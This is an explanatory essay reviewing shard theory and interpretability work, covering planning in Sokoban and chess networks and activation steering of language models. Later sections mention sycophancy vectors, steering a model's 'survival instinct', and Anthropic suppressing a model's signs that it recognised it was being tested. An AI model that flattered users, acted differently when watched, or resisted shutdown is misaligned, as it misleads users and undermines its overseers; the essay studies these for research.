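In the full model, some features can also be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, it correctly predicts the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% if episodes where the agent reached neither object are left out. A version that uses only the last training stage does much worse. A version that leaves out the order of the stages does almost as well as the full model, so what an agent trained on matters more than the order in which it trained.

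This is the best available evidence for shard theory's fifth claim, that we can predict an agent's goals from its training schedule, though Brown and Young don't present it that way. Their model gives each object one value regardless of the situation, so the evidence supports the idea that goals depend on training history, but not the idea that they switch on and off.

The particular features that agents learn may not carry over to other networks. Brown and Young's agents usually generalized by shape, but an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes favored color. After being trained to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek followed up that result in 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, where even random movement usually reaches an object. Each of Brown and Young's agents was trained only once, so individual preferences could partly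 reflect chance.

### Gridworld agents that imitate

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) studied a different kind of agent, a decision transformer, in a simple grid of squares. A decision transformer learns to imitate recorded play, and its input includes the amount of reward it should go on to obtain. In principle, the same network can therefore play well or badly depending on that amount.

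This would be a clear case of context changing an agent's apparent goal, but the control was imperfect. Bloom mentions in a reply to a reader that the agent tended to score around 0.8 when asked for 0.3. His follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, trained a three-layer transformer to imitate an agent that sees an instruction and then goes to whichever of two places matches it, so the changing target is part of the task. These networks learned by copying another agent, not from reward, so they provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning forms goals.

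### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game much harder to play with simple habits than the cheese maze.

The best-studied Sokoban agents are convolutional networks with memory. The network updates its internal grids several times before choosing each move. Its training is "model-free", which means nobody gives it a model of how the game works or a search procedure.

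*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network plans. The network has what the paper calls path channels, each of which represents pushing a box in one direction. A high activation on a square in the "right" channel means if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

Take a simplified row with a box on square 1, a target on square 4, and nothing in between:

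1. The network starts a path at the box, with a high value on square 1 of the "right" channel.
2. It also starts one at the target. A box can reach square 4 from the left only if the agent pushes it right from square 3, so square 3 gets a high value too.
3. The network's convolutional filters extend both paths. A push to the right from square 1 puts the box on square 2, so the high value spreads there.
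4. The paths meet. Squares 1, 2 and 3 now all have high values, which together make up a plan to push the box right three times.
5. If there were a wall on square 3, the network would put a negative value there. This would work against the direct path, and a successful plan would need to go round the wall using the other channels.

The filters in the third step encode how each push changes a box's position. In effect, the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

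### Do the plans control the agent?

A pattern that looks like a plan could be a by-product of choosing actions some other way. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this possibility in a similar network that they trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

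The researchers first trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square, if at all, from the activations at that square. They trained a second probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of the agent's intended moves, which showed it extending routes from boxes and targets, dropping routes that turned out to be blocked, and sometimes assigning a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate.

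They then edited the agent's plans in two types of level, with 200 levels of each. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

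| Layer edited | Walking route | Same, random directions | Pushing route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, and their success rates varied a lot. But the gap is large, especially in the third layer, so these activations help control what the agent does.

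*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network's internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, a behavior rewarded in training that gave it more time to compute before making a push it couldn't undo.

Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network with a design more like the maze network's. This finding weakens Turner's suggestion that such networks can hardly learn to search. Bush and colleagues do not settle whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

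### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network alone looks ahead within a single forward pass.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero in positions where the network finds a single best line of play. Activations on the squares of future moves were unusually important to its choice of the current move, and parts of the network carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network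 can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, and that how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network finds the right move partway through the forward pass but chooses another at the end. It concludes that look-ahead still works in these positions, but learned priors, or general preferences for some moves over others, override it.

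### Does planning rule out contextual goals?

A planner needs a goal, but that goal could change with the situation. A planning mouse might work out a route to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. The Sokoban and chess results therefore refute only the view that trained networks consist entirely of reflexes. Turner doesn't hold that view, as his exchange about DreamerV3 shows.

It is unclear whether a planning agent judges outcomes by the same standard in every situation. The Sokoban edits give some evidence of a stable goal, because they changed the agent's route but it usually still solved the level. In the maze, by contrast, retargeting changed where the mouse ended up. But an agent has little opportunity to show a second goal in Sokoban, because every level has the same objective and the targets can be anywhere.

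A Sokoban version of the maze experiment would be a better test, but none of these studies tried it. Researchers could train a planning network with the targets always near the top-right corner, then move the targets. Because they can read the plan before the agent acts, they could see whether paths start from the targets, from the corner, or from the targets in some levels and the corner in others. The last result would show an agent that plans and has contextual goals.

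It is also unclear what should count as a goal in the chess results. A preference that overrides look-ahead only in some positions is a shard in the broad sense. It could also be a rule of thumb that usually helps the network win, as we would expect from a player with one objective and limited time to think. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find positions where the network internally represents a move as losing but plays it anyway because of the learned preference.

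## How did the maze work lead to steering language models?

After the cheese vector worked in a few mazes in January 2023, Turner guessed that similar vectors would work in language models. By May, his team was steering the language model GPT-2-XL with the difference between its activations on two short prompts. This is one form of activation steering, also called activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations without retraining. It takes little compute and often works, but its effects vary with the model, the behaviour and the strength of the edit. Its success is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space, but much weaker evidence for shard theory.

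### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

Earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models led Turner to wonder whether a difference in activations would give him a cheese vector. When it did, he wrote down the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which holds that simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change properties of a model that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, an experimenter could run a model on one prompt that leads to nice completions and another that doesn't, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" to later forward passes.

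Turner illustrated this with an imaginary experiment. A researcher records someone's brain activity while they watch television at home, once with the smell of a donut in the room and once without, and later adds the difference to their brain activity at work. If the conjecture held for brains, the person would then want a donut. Turner also imagined subtracting a "reasoning about deception" vector from an AI system. If vectors didn't interfere with each other, and each could be added or subtracted, strongly or weakly, or left out, ten of them would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million.

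He recorded his confidence in three versions of the claim and updated it twice:

| Claim | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It works at least as well as blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

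Turner lowered his figure for language models to 35% because he had failed to find other useful vectors for the maze agent. He raised it to 65%, only five points above his first guess, after he found the top-right vector and learned of related work. He added that whether such edits would work well, deeply or reliably was a separate question.

Before publishing any language-model results, Turner asked readers to predict whether the team would find vectors for truth-telling, love, accepting death and speaking French. In May, the team reported a working love vector and one that made completions more accepting of death. They tried for about an hour to find a French vector but didn't succeed.

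Turner also admitted that he didn't understand why adding vectors worked in the maze network. The edited activations might be unlike those any real maze produces, and the network is highly nonlinear. Addition is a more natural operation in GPT-2-XL, which is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each piece of text, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to that list, and a steering vector is added in the same way.

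### How activation addition works

The fullest account of the method is by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They call it activation addition. It has five steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, so pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
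2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every token, just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient that sets the strength of the edit.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt. At the chosen layer, add the scaled vector to the activations of the first few tokens, then let the forward pass continue.

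The arithmetic is the same as for the cheese vector. Suppose the user's prompt is "I hate you because", the layer is 6 and the coefficient is 5. In GPT-2-XL, each token has 1,600 numbers in the residual stream, but the table uses one made-up number per token for simplicity. "Hate" takes two tokens, so "Love" is followed by a space to match.

| | Start of text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
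|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" | −10 | 8 | 1 | | |
| "Hate" | −10 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | −2 | | |
| Difference × 5 | 0 | 15 | −10 | | |
| "I hate you because" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| Steered | −10 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-2-XL reads from left to right, so the marker at the start of the text has the same activations whatever follows it, and the first column never changes. The edit directly changes only the activations for "I" and "hate", but later layers carry its effects forward to the other tokens and so to the words the model writes next.

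With these settings, the real model continued the prompt with "you're a wonderful person". Without steering, it wrote "you're a coward". The team chose this as the best of three attempts, so the example shows that the method can work but not how often.

Some attempts failed, and the failures are hard to explain. The "Love" vector didn't work unless the team subtracted something from it, such as the "Hate" vector. "Anger" minus "Calm" made completions angrier, but the same words in lower case had little effect. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences, while the anger vector still gave coherent text at 2,000. The model rescales its activations before each layer uses them, which explains how text can stay coherent at 2,000, but not why the wedding vector broke it at 100.

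The team also tried to add a rule that the model should follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, but the model produced nonsense. At the time, the team could make the model mention something but couldn't give it a conditional instruction.

### Is a steering vector just an extra word?

Turner and colleagues tested in two ways whether adding a wedding vector has the same effect as putting the word "wedding" in the prompt.

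They first took the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" from the very start of the network, where they represent little more than the words, and added the difference at layer 20. This made the completions hardly any angrier. Adding the difference between activations recorded at layer 20 did make them angrier, so the first 20 layers must add something that the words alone lack.

The second test used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The table gives the perplexity after each change divided by the original perplexity, so a number below 1 means better prediction:

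| Change | Sentences about weddings | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a "weddings" vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Putting the word "weddings" before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Both changes improved the model on text about weddings, but the extra word made it 13% worse on everything else. This is good evidence that the two work differently. It doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings would ask for it rather than put that word in front of an unrelated sentence.

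The team also compared the anger vector with random vectors of the same size. The random vectors changed the model's next-word probabilities more but did not make the text angrier. Random numbers had made the mouse behave incoherently in the maze, but at a coefficient of 1 they seemed to have little effect on GPT-2-XL's text.

### What the measurements show

Adding a wedding vector at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, where it worked best, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

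In the latest version of the paper, Turner and colleagues also steered two larger models, OPT and LLaMA-3, with a love-minus-hate vector. They tried to make completions less toxic and to make the models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They measured disfluency as the perplexity of the completions under another model, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Score without steering | Score with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
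|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Negative review turned positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

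Steering moved every score in the intended direction but made every set of completions less fluent. Toxicity fell by only about 5% for LLaMA-3.

The paper claims the best results so far for turning negative reviews positive, but the claim depends on results from LLaMA-3, a newer model than its competitors used. On OPT, a rival method called PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time, against 56.4% for activation addition, but PREADD's text was much less fluent, with a disfluency of 67.1.

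Prompting did badly in these tests, raising OPT's toxicity to 0.200 and its disfluency to 54.3. But OPT was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence about how steering compares with prompting a modern assistant.

The researchers checked for side effects by adding the wedding vector while GPT-2-XL completed 29,774 factual sentences. They found a negligible effect on its accuracy, but they didn't test reasoning. They also doubted that the method could teach a model a new skill, which fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can do.

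### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts contains every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. For example, "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and number of tokens as well as in meaning. The next step was to average the vectors from many pairs.

In the summer of 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* made a steering vector from a dataset on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The vector could raise or lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. This suggested that flattering a user's opinions and repeating popular errors share a direction in the model's activations.

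Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this approach into a general method. Each pair consists of an example that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, such as a factual answer and a made-up one. With *N* pairs,

steering vector = (1/*N*) × sum of (activations for the positive example − activations for the negative example).

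Rimsky and colleagues also add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it acts directly on each word of the answer. Activation addition instead adds it at a few tokens at the start of the prompt. A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

If the irrelevant differences are random, averaging over *N* pairs shrinks them by a factor of √*N*, so 900 pairs reduce them to a thirtieth of their usual size in a single pair. Differences that always go the same way don't shrink. Tom White had this problem in 2016 with a "smile vector" for generated faces. Women in his dataset smiled more often than men, so adding the vector also made faces look less masculine until he balanced the two groups.

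The two-way control differs from the maze results, where adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing. One likely reason is that the maze vectors compared something with its absence. The wedding vector, which compared "wedding" with a blank space, also worked in only one direction at layer 16. A vector that contrasts a behaviour with its opposite can steer the model toward either one.

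Turner expected steering to reduce sycophancy further than fine-tuning could. In the forum discussion of the Llama 2 results, one researcher suspected that Meta hadn't trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would remove it. A later commenter thought the evidence had proved the researcher right. Fine-tuning alone had almost eliminated sycophancy, and steering didn't measurably reduce it further. Steering could still make a fine-tuned model more sycophantic.

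### Who should get the credit?

Vector arithmetic in neural networks is much older than the maze project. By 2013, researchers knew that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". By 2016, image researchers were using vector arithmetic to add smiles to faces. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues added steering vectors to the activations of a small version of GPT-2 and could make it produce almost any sentence they chose. They had to find each vector by optimization, gradually adjusting its numbers until the model wrote the target sentence.

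Turner and colleagues review this history and claim a narrower advance. Their vectors need no optimization, only two forward passes and a subtraction. They credit one other group, Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues, with independently developing a similar method, called inference-time intervention. Li's group trained probes to find the attention heads (parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens) whose activations differ between true and false statements. It then shifted those heads' activations along the difference between the average for true statements and the average for false ones. This method takes dozens of examples, and Li's group tested it only on truthfulness.

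In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one feature inside the model. Turner responded that the maze paper and the GPT-2 paper got too little credit for the growth of activation engineering. He noted that he had given the idea a 60% chance of working in language models after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes. He has since called this conjecture his most successful prediction.

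He has a reasonable case, though he overstates it. He wrote that he made the forecast well before anyone had tried steering vectors on large language models, but Subramani's earlier work had used them on GPT-2, unless that model is too small to count. His 60% forecast was also not very bold, and he had lowered it to 35% by early March. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by finding a feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and fixing it at a high value, rather than by using a difference between prompts. That is closer to setting channel 55 to +5.5 than to subtracting the cheese vector.

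Recent papers cite the GPT-2 work, including *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) and *SteerCheck* (2026). There is a stronger case that the maze paper has been neglected. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) traces the method back to the GPT-2 paper and doesn't mention the maze work.

### How well does steering work now?

Raj measured how far contrastive activation addition can change a model's behaviour before it damages the model's other abilities. The study covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and "survival instinct". For each behaviour and each direction of steering, Raj limited how much accuracy the model could lose on any of three standard benchmarks. Raj then chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most within that limit and tested it, unchanged, on new questions.

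| Allowed loss of accuracy | Edits that still passed on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

To pass, an edit had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. The changes in behaviour carried over well from the first questions to the new ones (rank correlation 0.945), so most of the difference between the rows comes from the accuracy requirement.

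The 1-point row looks worse than it is, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose an edit corrects 2% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and makes another 2% wrong. Its true effect on accuracy is zero, but the lower end of a 95% interval would be about one point below zero, so the edit could easily fail.

Edits that passed all three benchmarks could still damage abilities that Raj hadn't protected. Some also had uneven effects when the model wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Raj concludes that steering has a usable range that depends on the model, the behaviour and the layer, and isn't a "universal control knob".

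The learned directions matter, because they worked much better than random vectors of the same size and vectors made from shuffled examples. They also did better than vectors that disturb the model's unrelated outputs by the same amount, a control based on a principle from *SteerCheck*.

Raj cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that had already found steering unreliable, with effects that varied widely between prompts, concepts and models. The 2025 study, *Steering off course*, criticized the field for testing methods on only a few models each. One possible cause of the unreliability is the problem Goodfire raises, that some concepts don't lie on a straight line.

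How well steering compares with other methods depends on the task. In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, prompting steered models better than any method that edits activations, and fine-tuning came second. Even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe a study of programming concepts in which steering was about as effective as fine-tuning. Prompting is usually the obvious first choice for someone who can write a prompt and only cares about the output. Steering has other advantages: its strength can be adjusted continuously, it takes up no space in the prompt, and it lets researchers test what a direction in the model's activations does.

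AI companies have used steering mostly as a research tool. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, each of which is the average difference in activations between answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that don't. They used the vectors to detect when a model was shifting towards a trait. They also added the vectors during fine-tuning, so that the model's weights needed to change less to produce the trait. In its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year, Anthropic suppressed internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested, to see how it would behave without them.

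### Does successful steering support shard theory?

Julian Schulz, a researcher whom Turner's team quoted in the first GPT-2 write-up, explained why editing activations might change an agent's goal. A network's weights determine its general behaviour, and its activations represent its current situation. If an agent has one fixed objective, that objective should be in the weights, and editing the activations shouldn't change it. But if different situations trigger different goals, the activations must reflect which goal is active, and an experimenter should be able to switch goals by editing them. Schulz added that steering an agent towards a goal for which it has no shard might be harder.

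Turner and colleagues similarly speculate, in one sentence of their discussion, that activation addition changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". Their main conclusion is more modest. They hypothesize that networks represent input features as directions in activation space, and that a direction such as love versus hate stays roughly the same across many inputs. They regard successful steering as evidence that the model uses these directions, at least in the contexts they examined.

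The steering results can be explained just by assuming that concepts are directions that later layers use. If so, adding a direction should change the output whether the model has many goals, one goal or none. Steering worked for weddings, for anger and, in some completions, for the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and none of these is a goal. GPT-2-XL also never had any reinforcement learning, so shard theory, which is about the effects of reinforcement, makes no direct prediction about it.

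Successful steering is therefore only weak evidence for shard theory. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that steering is certain to work if shard theory is true, and 90% likely to work if the model instead has a single objective and represents concepts as directions. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50% chance would, after seeing steering work, give shard theory a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

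A steering vector may appear to give a model a new goal when it has only changed how the model represents its situation. For example, if a model's only objective is to give readers what they want, a vector that makes it represent the reader as someone who enjoys flattery will make it flatter them without changing that objective. The dispute over channel 55 was also about whether an intervention had changed the agent's goal or only its representation of the maze.

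Some behaviours that Raj steered do sound like goals, such as survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). But the main tests compare the probabilities of two written answers. For example, they show that steering changes what a model writes about being shut down, though they don't give the model a task in which it could try to avoid shutdown.

Shard theory also makes claims about when a goal becomes active. A steering vector's success can't show what normally triggers a behaviour, because the experimenter adds the vector whatever the situation. Researchers could learn more by measuring how active a direction is in different situations without steering the model. For instance, they could reward a model for flattery in conversations about cooking and for bluntness in conversations about law, then test it on new topics. Shard theory predicts that the flattery direction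 will be most active on topics that resemble cooking, and that removing it will change the answers there and hardly anywhere else. If the direction instead followed the model's estimate of what each user wanted, whatever the topic, a single objective would be the better explanation.
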